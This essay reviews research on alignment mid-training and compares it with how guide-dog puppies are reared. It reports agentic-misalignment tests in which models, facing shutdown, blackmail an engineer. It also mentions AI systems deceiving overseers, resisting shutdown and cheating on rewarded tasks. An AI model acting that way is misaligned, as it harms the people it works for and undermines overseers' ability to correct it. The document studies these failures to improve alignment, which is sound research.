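Ettinger's team used mid-training to give Olmo 3 skills such as maths and coding, while other researchers have used it to give models values. In alignment mid-training, a model trains on documents that describe the values, rules or character its developers want it to have, before training on examples of how an assistant should respond.

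Alignment mid-training comes before training on examples because examples often fit more than one motive. Suppose the assistant in the examples always recommends the cheapest ladder, which is also the safest. A model trained on them might learn to prefer low prices or to prefer safety, and the difference would show only when the cheapest ladder was dangerous. Advocates of alignment mid-training claim that training on documents about safety first would lead the model to learn the safety motive. Several experiments support this claim, but in a large public test, a model's preference for rules over profit collapsed when 2% of the examples contradicted the documents.

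### Two values behind one preference

Li, Wichers and colleagues tested the idea in *Model Spec midtraining* (2026). A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. In one experiment, the mid-training documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America. The fine-tuning examples, which fit both values, then showed an assistant favouring cream cheese. If the idea is right, the same fine-tuning should produce a model that favours low prices after the first set of documents and a pro-American model after the second.

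Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models as closely as the published material allowed. They pointed out that documents praising America can make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever examples follow. The claim requires more than that, because the documents should matter more when the ambiguous examples follow them. To measure this, the team calculated

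combined effect = (*B* − *E*) − (*D* − *N*)

*B* is the model's score for the value in question after both documents and examples, *E* after examples only, *D* after documents only and *N* after neither. An asterisk in the table marks a result whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
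| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Seven of the twelve results are positive by this standard, though Gemma's result for America is only barely so. The effects are inconsistent. Mistral-Nemo had the largest effect for affordability and almost none for America, while Llama had the largest for America and none for affordability. If documents reliably supplied a motive for the examples, a model that responded to one set should usually respond to the other.

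Li's team reported much larger effects on agentic misalignment, a model's tendency to do harm in pursuit of its goal when using tools such as email. In one test, the model reads emails revealing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and the researchers count how often it tries to blackmail the engineer. Baines and colleagues tested the models that Li's team released and found similar rates of misbehaviour.

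| Training | Qwen2.5, Li's figure | Qwen2.5, retested | Qwen3, Li's figure | Qwen3, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| With examples of good behaviour | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| With documents, then the examples | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

For Qwen2.5, the documents made most of the difference. For Qwen3, the examples achieved nearly all of the improvement without them.

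### Stories about well-behaved AI

Anthropic's own Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in such tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

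Examples of good conduct alone helped little. The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up an unethical shortcut very similar to those in the tests, and the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so the further improvement probably came from the reasons. Without them, a transcript doesn't show whether the assistant passed up the shortcut on principle or for some unrelated reason.

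Documents can also supply reasons. Anthropic's researchers generated texts about Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, and added fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on this mixture before a generic round of chat fine-tuning cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

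To find out whether the effect lasts, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents, then on either generic fine-tuning data or one of two sets of examples about values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The models trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage on tests of agentic misalignment, questions about the constitution and a broader automated assessment.

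The team chose reinforcement learning tasks that targeted harmlessness, so later training pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. This weakens the evidence of durability. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic has used the techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and those models behave better, but the company also improved its examples and training tasks over the same period.

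### Early or late documents

The cost of alignment mid-training depends partly on when the documents have to appear. If they work when added at the end of pretraining, a developer can use them on an existing model, but if they must appear throughout, the developer has to train a new model for every revision.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared the options in models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first generated two sets of documents about AI systems in difficult situations, such as having the chance to deceive their overseers or resist a shutdown. The AI acts well in one set and badly in the other. They scored each model by how often it chose the bad course of action over the good one across 4,174 questions.

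Before any post-training, the ordinary model picked the bad action on 45% of the questions related to the documents. After training on the good examples, which made up about 1% of its text, it picked the bad action on 9%. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions that the researchers had held back when writing the documents, so the model had not merely memorised the answers. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51% on the related questions and had no effect on the others.

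For the timing comparison, one model met the good documents throughout its training, another only in mid-training (the last 9%), and another only in an extra stage at the very end. Tice's team call this stage the final 1%, although its 1 billion tokens are closer to 0.2% of the total. The results differ before and after post-training:

- Before post-training, the later the documents came, the more they reduced the choice of bad actions.
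- After post-training, the model that had met them throughout did best, at 13.2%, but the model that had met them only at the end was close behind, at 15.2%.

A gap of two points between single training runs could easily be chance. The model with documents throughout also trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while each of the late models trained on about 0.5 billion. The late documents therefore had far more effect per token, at least in the short term. One likely reason is that little or no other training had followed to weaken their effect. Post-training then removed the advantage of coming last.

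Freedman's team gave each treated puppy one week indoors and varied the age at which it happened. No model in this comparison trained on the documents early and then stopped, so the comparison can't show whether the effects of early documents would have lasted. They may not have, since a model trained throughout on documents about badly behaved AI was better behaved than the ordinary model after identical post-training. Only documents placed late in training caused an increase in bad choices that survived post-training.

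Post-training here consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. It did not include reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, which leading laboratories now use heavily.

### The same documents at OpenAI

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI tested Tice's documents on a larger model with that kind of post-training. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in maths, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

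On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original experiment. The order did not hold on tests less closely related to the documents. In chat tests, the models trained on either kind of document generally scored about the same, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. The main exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the model trained on good behaviour did better, and a test of concern for human well-being, where the model trained on bad behaviour did. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

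The researchers suggest that documents of either kind make AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model, which may help later training to correct it. If so, the documents' topic matters more than the lesson they teach. However, the experiment is evidence against only one recipe. The researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that a description of the intended values might work better than fictional scenarios.

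Anthropic and OpenAI used different documents and different later training. Anthropic's documents described a particular character in depth, and its reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's documents were brief scenarios about AI in general, and its reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. Training a model on constitution documents and then using reinforcement learning on maths and code alone would show which difference mattered, but nobody has published that experiment.

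### Compassion for animals

Ordinary fine-tuning can also wear away unrelated values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose to study compassion for animals because developers' usual training barely covers it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animal welfare as normal for competent institutions and helpful AI assistants, without ever instructing anyone to care about animals. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions and answers in which an assistant replied compassionately.

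The researchers scored both copies on 26 questions about dilemmas in areas such as farming and wildlife management, with another AI model as the judge. They then continued training both on ordinary instruction examples.

| Ordinary examples added | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Training on documents had a much larger effect at first, but that copy lost nearly 29 points within 2,500 unrelated examples, and by 5,000 the two copies were level. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that training on documents is the more robust method. Their figures support only the weaker claim that it starts higher and keeps part of its lead for a while. The comparison is also uneven, because the first copy trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on 0.19 million.

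The order of training may explain why the effect faded faster than in Tice's models. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a model that had already learned to act as an assistant, while Tice's team added theirs before that stage. In a separate experiment on the base version of Llama, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered the compassion score, while reinforcement learning with AI feedback left it intact.

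### A shipping clerk with two motives

Unlike the experiments above, one by Baines and colleagues controlled precisely how far the fine-tuning examples agreed with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to crews, and wrote two policies for the clerk. Under the first, the Charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three voyages that week and holds any specialty the voyage needs. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules settle ties. The Charter never mentions cost. Under the second policy, Coin, the clerk picks the crew with the lowest total quote.

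The researchers could make the policies agree or disagree by changing the crews' prices. In one of their fine-tuning examples, a voyage needs three sailors for five days, a skill of at least 4 and a specialty in tide timing, which all five crews have. The table shows each crew's total fees.

| Crew | Skill | Total quote (coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
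| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is the only crew with enough skill and also the cheapest, so it is the correct answer under both policies. If Uvara had quoted 375, the correct answer would still be Kest under the Charter but would be Uvara under the Coin policy.

The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters, and two smaller Gemma models. Mid-training used up to 1 billion tokens for GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million for the larger Gemma and 50 million for the smaller. Half of the text was general, to limit forgetting, and half was invented paperwork, such as memos, logbooks and audit reports, describing clerks who followed one of the policies. Control models had only general text. The models then went through ordinary instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 examples of voyages with the correct crew. The researchers then tested them on voyages where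 the policies disagreed.

### When 2% of the examples disagree

With only ambiguous examples, the documents determined the result. GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time after Charter documents and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after Coin documents. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with voyages on which the policies disagreed and the correct answer went against the documents. Each cell in the table gives the share of choices that followed the Charter, then the share that picked the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

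| Fine-tuning examples | After Charter documents | After general text only | After Coin documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 90% / 7% | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% |
| 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% / 82% | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% |
| 2% favour the Charter | 92% / 5% | 77% / 9% | 38% / 46% |

The Charter documents raised the share of Charter choices from 37% to 90% when every example was ambiguous, but only from 5% to 13% when 2% of the examples contradicted them. Using five times as many documents made little difference. A version trained on a billion tokens of mid-training text still chose the Charter's crew only 17% of the time after the contrary examples.

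The result in the other direction is less clear than Baines and colleagues suggest. After 164 contrary examples, the model with Coin documents still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's (46% against 38%), although the researchers write that the examples reversed the preference in both cases. The control model chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time after the same examples, so the Coin documents had a strong effect. The researchers acknowledge this as the one case of real resistance. In the larger Gemma model, the Coin documents added only 6 points.

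A few contrary examples can have a large effect because they are the only ones that distinguish the two policies. Before the team changed the 164 examples, both policies fitted all the fine-tuning data. Afterwards, the Coin policy of choosing the cheapest crew fitted every example, while following the Charter fitted only 98% of them, so training favoured the Coin policy wherever the two differed. On this reading, the documents determine which policy the model learns only when the fine-tuning examples fit both.

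But a broken tie can't be the whole explanation. In another run, 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest were ambiguous. Neither policy had an advantage, yet the disagreement among the examples was enough to remove most of the documents' effect.

Contrary examples did less damage in Li's agentic tests. Baines's team retrained Qwen2.5 with documents and then with examples, 2% of which showed bad behaviour, and the rate of misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents it was 65%, so the documents still prevented about half of the misbehaviour. When 20% of the examples were bad, the rate was 67%, the same as for a model with only ordinary training. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its starting level only when 80% of the examples were bad.

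Li's own graph had suggested that the method resisted bad examples better than this. But the graph started at about 50% misbehaviour with no bad examples, which left the curve little room to rise. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 5% for that condition.

### Rules that no example showed

Developers also hope that documents will teach behaviour they cannot demonstrate. Baines's team tested this with documents that covered all seven of the Charter's rules for choosing crews, and fine-tuning examples that all favoured the Charter but never depended on two of those rules. The two were the weekly limit on voyages and the tie-break that favours crews which have deferred more often.

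Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly with or without the documents. On voyages where the correct choice depended on the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% and the larger Gemma's from 26% to 37%. These are real gains, but neither model applied those two rules reliably.

About half of the documents contained worked examples, in which a clerk applied a rule to particular crews. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of the two undemonstrated rules with the same amount of general description. In a separate run on the smaller Gemma, with ambiguous fine-tuning, removing every worked example cut the share of Charter choices from 65% to 37%, not far above a control model's 22%. Much of what the documents taught therefore seems to have come from the demonstrations in them. This matters most for behaviour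 that nobody knows how to demonstrate, where developers would most like descriptions to work.

A second invented subject gave a worse result. The team wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language Python with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The examples demonstrated four of the rules and left out four others. With more examples, GLM-4.5-Air's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76% to 91%, but its use of the omitted rules fell from 75% to 50%. The smallest model's use of the omitted rules fell from 48% to 9%. One plausible cause is that none of the programs in the examples used those rules, so the models learned not to use them either.

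### Knowing the Charter and ignoring it

The contrary examples changed the models' choices but not how they talked. Baines's team compared the GLM-4.5-Air model that followed the Charter 90% of the time with the one that followed it 13% of the time. Both did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter and listed its rules about as fully when asked how they would choose a crew. They were also equally likely to favour following a rule over making a profit in everyday situations.

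In Anthropic's experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, but the fine-tuning contained no deliberate contradictions. Still, Kutasov and colleagues found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Baines's team also tried reinforcement learning in place of supervised examples, rewarding the model for choosing the right crew on ambiguous voyages. They needed a model that could reason at length, so they trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting parameter changes to the finished public version. After fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, this model followed the Charter more often than a control did, by 34 points according to the main text and 20 according to the full results table. After reinforcement learning without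 a reasoning step, the difference was 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

When the model could reason before answering, the documents initially had a moderate effect, which reinforcement learning slightly reduced. In its reasoning, the model often used the Charter's ideas to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, before choosing the cheapest one. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

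### How much the shipping test proves

Most results come from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The task is much simpler than the situations that worry safety researchers. The team's ordinary instruction training used about a tenth of the tokens in Olmo 3's full post-training and, outside the reinforcement learning experiments, included no reasoning training. More post-training might weaken the documents' effect further, as in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, or strengthen it if the training rewarded the same values, as at Anthropic.

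The examples may also have been unusually poor training material. Most contained only a line naming the crew, without the reasons that made the examples at Anthropic effective. Baines and colleagues tried adding remarks in which the clerk said it was acting under the Charter, but these had no strong effect. The remarks did not explain how the Charter's rules led to the choice, so the lack of reasons could still explain the weak result. Reminding a trained model at test time to follow the Charter also made little difference, unless the prompt contained the full list of rules.

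Other recent work points to similar limits. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional midtraining* (Cho et al., 2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist pressure or when fine-tuning conflicted with the documents. *Inoculation midtraining with learned neologisms* (O'Brien et al., 2026) showed that mid-training can influence which traits a model carries over from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though the result depended on details of the training set-up.

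Baines's team based their method on published descriptions, and they expect that the leading laboratories have better ones. If so, the laboratories could show this by repeating the 2% test on their own models, with their own documents, and publishing the results.

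## How far does early rearing correspond to a stage of AI training?

Guide-dog rearing and mid-training both affect later behavior. On most other points they differ, or evidence is missing for one of them. Writers on AI have often compared training a model to raising a child or to evolution. None of them seems to have considered guide dogs, so this comparison has had no outside scrutiny.

### Five tests

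| Question | Rearing a guide dog | Mid-training a model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the stage distinct in time? | Yes. It runs from birth to the return at 13 to 16 months, though the puppy's carers change twice | Loosely. Developers decide where it begins and ends |
| Does it cause later differences? | Yes for contact with people and probably for early handling, but unproven for mothering and the raiser's home | Yes. Controlled runs show gains in skills and changes in choices |
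| Does it change how later training takes hold, beyond teaching the task? | Unknown. Studies record who qualified, not how well each dog took to its lessons | Yes, in a few artificial tasks |
| Does a window close? | Yes for first contact with people, at about 14 weeks | Perhaps for code, in small models. Documents about values still worked when they came last |
| Does the effect survive contrary experience? | The harm from isolation does. The benefits of good rearing are largely untested | Often not. Contrary examples making up 2% of fine-tuning removed most of one effect |

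Early rearing is more clearly a stage than mid-training is, because much of its timing depends on the puppy's biological development. A puppy's eyes open at about two weeks regardless of what the school does. Mid-training has no comparable timetable. Liu and colleagues define it as any phase between two other training stages, usually shorter than the one before and longer than the one after, and they allow for several in a row. The formative period has no sharp end in dogs either. Chastant notes that weaning, juvenile growth and even neutering can have lasting effects on a dog's health.

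The causal evidence is better for models than for dogs, although the effect does not appear in all models. The smallest model in Baines and colleagues' shipping-clerk experiment had 4 billion parameters, and the documents did not change its behavior at any amount from 1 million to 50 million tokens.

The question about later training matters most, because puppies do not practise guiding in the whelping pool, and a stage that only gives a head start on the task is not much like rearing. Liu's team argue that mid-training can influence fine-tuning only through the parameters it leaves as a starting point. Those parameters could give the model a head start, change how it responds to new examples, or both. The team compared patterns of activity inside models with 70 million parameters. During fine-tuning on code, the final layer changed less in a model that had already trained on code than in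 one that had not. After fine-tuning, the two models' internal patterns were very similar, although the model with earlier code training still predicted code better, so mid-training seems mostly to have given it a head start.

The shipping task is better evidence that earlier training can change what a model learns from later training. After training on identical, ambiguous examples, one model followed the Charter and another chose the cheapest crew, depending on the documents each had been trained on before. The equivalent in dogs would be early rearing that changes what a dog learns from the same lessons, or how many sessions it needs to learn to stop at a kerb.

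Liu's results with code suggest more than a closing window. In the smaller models, a mix of 80% code gave the best coding results when it began early, but did much worse than a 10% mix when both began late. Documents about values show little sign of a window, since Tice's team found that, after post-training, documents added late worked almost as well as documents spread throughout.

Where AI training does have a sensitive period like a puppy's, the two periods end for different reasons. A puppy that meets nobody still becomes wary of strangers as it matures, whereas a model changes only when someone trains it. A developer who has trained a model for too long can also go back to an earlier saved copy.

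Contrary experience does not always remove an effect. In the shipping task, the crew that the Charter favoured cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest, on average. Baines's team also fixed this price gap at different sizes. A model fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples kept following the Charter as the gap widened. After the 2% of contrary examples, the model abandoned the Charter much more readily as the gap widened. The documents' influence probably survived best where following the Charter cost little.

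Chastant's figures on birth weight suggest that a test soon after rearing could miss a difference that appears later, though they concern puppies' bodies rather than their behaviour. Underweight newborns differ from their littermates in body shape and gut bacteria, and these differences disappear by about a month of age. Yet in one group of Labradors, 70% of those born underweight were overweight or obese as adults, against 47% of the others. Underweight newborns' higher risk of early death is easier to reverse, because it falls almost to normal if they grow well enough in their first two days.

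### Raising a model like a child

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. According to *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), he traced the adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience. In a guide dog these are roughly breeding, formal training and everything in between, so most of rearing falls under "other experience".

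Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, revive the idea for language models. They object that developers add values only after a model has its abilities, which leaves the values superficial and easy for users to remove. They would instead rewrite the pretraining text as the experience of a single narrator. For example, instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would train on an account by someone reading the book today. Simple subjects would come first and ethical dilemmas later, and the text would convey the developer's values from the first token. They are wary of treating models as people, but point out that humans are the only known example of a general intelligence that acquires human values.

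Aydin's team suggest that the window for deep alignment may already have closed when post-training begins, but they report no experiments, and they cite theoretical work on the limits of alignment rather than a study that varied the timing. Tice's results count against the suggestion, at least in the models that Tice's team tested. Another practical difficulty is that an existing model would have to do the rewriting, and its own values would be the superficial kind that Aydin's team criticise. They reply that such a model misbehaves mainly when a user manipulates it, which would not happen in a closed setting.

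A deeper objection is that kind treatment helps make children kind partly because evolution gave them brains that respond to it that way. A network will not respond like a child unless its design or earlier training makes it do so. Similarly, a few hours of human company may be enough to socialize a puppy because people have bred dogs for friendliness over many generations, and the same hours would not tame every animal.

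Drechsler and Plump accept the developmental view but add a safeguard that no child has. They would write selected values as explicit rules, ranked by priority, which a separate program checks when the system chooses an action. For example, if an attacker asks where someone is, the program prefers lying, because protecting a life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50. Fine-tuning the model would not alter these rules, whereas it could alter values that exist only in the model's parameters. But the program depends on a correct description of the situation, so it would pass a manipulative message that the system wrongly classed as harmless. Their demonstration is a small program that applies the rules to situations described by hand, and it does not include a model trained on the rules.

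*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) compares alignment to what family and school do for a child. It recommends strict guidance at first, then a gradual transfer of decisions to the AI, starting in limited areas. Guide-dog schools similarly teach obedience but expect a dog to refuse a command that would lead into traffic. They also release many dogs from training before trusting any with that decision.

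*Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a review of De Kai's book *Raising AI*, gives the parental roles to companies. It treats the engineers who train a model as its early parents, the companies that deploy it as later parents, and the users as the surrounding community. The reviewer objects to blaming users for how a model turns out. Puppy raisers do not fit neatly into this scheme, because they receive a puppy before its formal training, whereas a deploying company usually receives a model after training.

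Other comparisons rest on measurements. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, during training, the patterns inside a model progress from those typical of children's language to some found only in adult brains. The review suggests that the structure of language may lead any learner along a similar path. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that such a resemblance does not establish a shared mechanism. Stronger evidence would come from changing the training method or the order of the data and checking whether development changes as the theory predicts. By that standard, the fact that rearing and mid-training both come in the middle is very weak evidence that they work alike.

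### Which stage is the best match?

Mid-training comes at a similar point to early rearing, after the stage that supplies most of the raw ability and before the one that teaches the job. The organisation in charge also chooses its content. But mid-training is a much smaller share of the whole. Rearing takes up about three-quarters of the time between a guide dog's birth and the end of its training (about 14 of roughly 19 months), while mid-training makes up 2% to 20% of training in the models that Liu's team list. Much of Olmo 3's mid-training was also practice at maths and code, which is closer to early guide lessons than to a puppy's year of outings to places such as shops.

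The first round of instruction tuning matches one part of the puppy raiser's work well. A raiser uses praise to teach a puppy to sit and to behave in public, and instruction tuning uses examples to teach a model to respond to requests. Both teach general behaviour before specialised training. Instruction tuning has little in common with the weeks in the whelping pool or with the puppy getting used to traffic and strangers.

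Rearing could also correspond to the whole of pretraining, if breeding corresponds to the choice of architecture and training method. Rearing and pretraining are both long, varied and only loosely related to the final job. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* supports a version of this view. It criticises forecasts of a sudden jump in AI abilities that rely on the history of human evolution. An animal learns throughout its life, with perhaps 1.2 billion learning steps in a human's first 20 years, but that learning is lost when it dies, and evolution then adjusts the species' genes only slightly. Developers do not train models this way, so the essay argues that learning within a single lifetime is a more informative comparison for AI training.

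Breeding resembles the way developers may try many training settings on small models and keep the best before starting a large run. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* accepts that this kind of search could be part of building advanced AI, but argues that people would still design most of the learning algorithm and could understand it. A breeder, by contrast, selects dogs without knowing what most of their genes do.

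Rearing is hard to match to pretraining mainly because a puppy is born with some abilities, such as finding a nipple on its first day, while a language model normally starts pretraining with random parameters. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a similar example, a zebra that runs minutes after birth, in his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He is wary of comparing models with animals, and calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because it provides a starting point with a lot already built in.

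Patel objected that evolution provides a way to acquire knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy partly agreed, and said that pretraining provides both knowledge and the ability to learn. On his view, pretraining corresponds to breeding and part of rearing, while mid-training and instruction tuning correspond to the rest of rearing.

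No single stage of AI training matches the whole of rearing. The year a puppy spends with its raiser resembles mid-training in its place in the sequence and instruction tuning in some of its content. Mothering matches least well, because a dam gives her puppies milk, warmth and company, and perhaps stress, none of which resembles text prediction.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Every stage of AI training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error or raise its reward. Several different processes shape a guide dog. Breeding determines which genes a puppy inherits, mothering may affect how its stress response develops, and an instructor rewards particular actions.

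This difference could make early effects last longer in dogs. A later stage of AI training can use the same method as an earlier one to push a model back toward its earlier behavior. An instructor cannot change a dog's genes, and may not be able to alter the effects of its mother's care on its stress response. Baines's team fine-tuned their model without changing its original parameters, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead. That may help explain why the model could still recite the Charter after it had stopped following it.

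A dam gives her puppies both genes and care, so researchers need to cross-foster puppies, as in the rat experiments, to separate the effects of the two. An AI developer can do the equivalent by giving any mid-training data to any pretrained model, as often as the budget allows. This is useful because the effect of the data can depend on the model: among six base models, the same documents about affordability had a large effect on one and none on another.

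Dogs may vary in a similar way. Chastant reports that Rottweilers and Labradors have nearly the same average birth weight (404 g and 410 g), but newborn Rottweilers are at very high risk of death below 345 g, compared with 248 g for Labradors. The same early setback can therefore be much more serious in one breed than in another, and a rearing method that works for one may not suit the other.

A puppy experiences events, while mid-training mostly gives a model descriptions of them. A puppy that visits a train station hears the trains and learns that nothing bad happens. A model trained on a story about a station only learns to predict the words. The first-person stories that Aydin's team propose would not remove this difference, because the model's actions would not affect what happens in them. Reinforcement learning is closer to an event, since the model acts and is then updated based on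 the result. Descriptions can also fail in ways that events cannot. Baines and colleagues cite research in which models failed to learn negations, so a document saying that clerks never choose by price might strengthen the link between clerks and price.

A puppy that turns out badly is one dog lost to the programme, but a developer can copy a finished model for millions of users, and every copy of a badly trained model has the same fault. Putting thousands of questions to copies of one model is like testing one puppy thousands of times, which shows precisely how that puppy behaves but not how another with the same upbringing would. In the experiment by Baines's team with an invented programming language, the confidence intervals come from tests of a single mid-training run, so they do not measure how much a second run would differ. The dog studies have few litters, but each litter is a new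 case.

### Two tempting lessons

Puppies whose mothers stood to nurse, which made feeding mildly difficult, were more likely to qualify as guide dogs. This is not a good reason for developers to make mid-training harder, because nobody has tested whether the difficulty helped the puppies, and the proposed benefit, learning to stay calm, has no counterpart in a network.

Difficulty also means something different for a network than for a puppy. Text that a model predicts badly produces larger adjustments to its parameters, which may or may not be useful. The available evidence does not favour early hardship. Blurring the pictures at the start of training did lasting damage to image networks, and most curricula, including the one Aydin's team propose, start with easy material. To test whether early difficulty helps, a developer would have to give copies of one model equal amounts of easier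 and harder text on the same subjects, and put them through identical post-training.

The two results that suggest one bad experience can undo a good upbringing are not alike. Puppies that a person had frightened succeeded less often, but the fright was a single event during rearing, and it may have been a sign that the dog was already fearful. In the AI study, 164 contrary examples overturned the effect of millions of tokens of documents. Those examples came after mid-training, in the fine-tuning itself, and all pointed the same way on the very task the researchers then tested. Baines's team typically went through their fine-tuning data two to four times, so the model probably processed contrary examples several hundred times in total.

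A closer equivalent of the fright would be a single harmful document in the mid-training text, but there is no evidence that one would matter. In Tice's experiment, even a steady supply of documents about badly behaved AI throughout training did not make the model behave worse after post-training. The 2% result also does not show that a dog's rearing is fragile, since some of the quarantined puppies at Guiding Eyes still succeeded.
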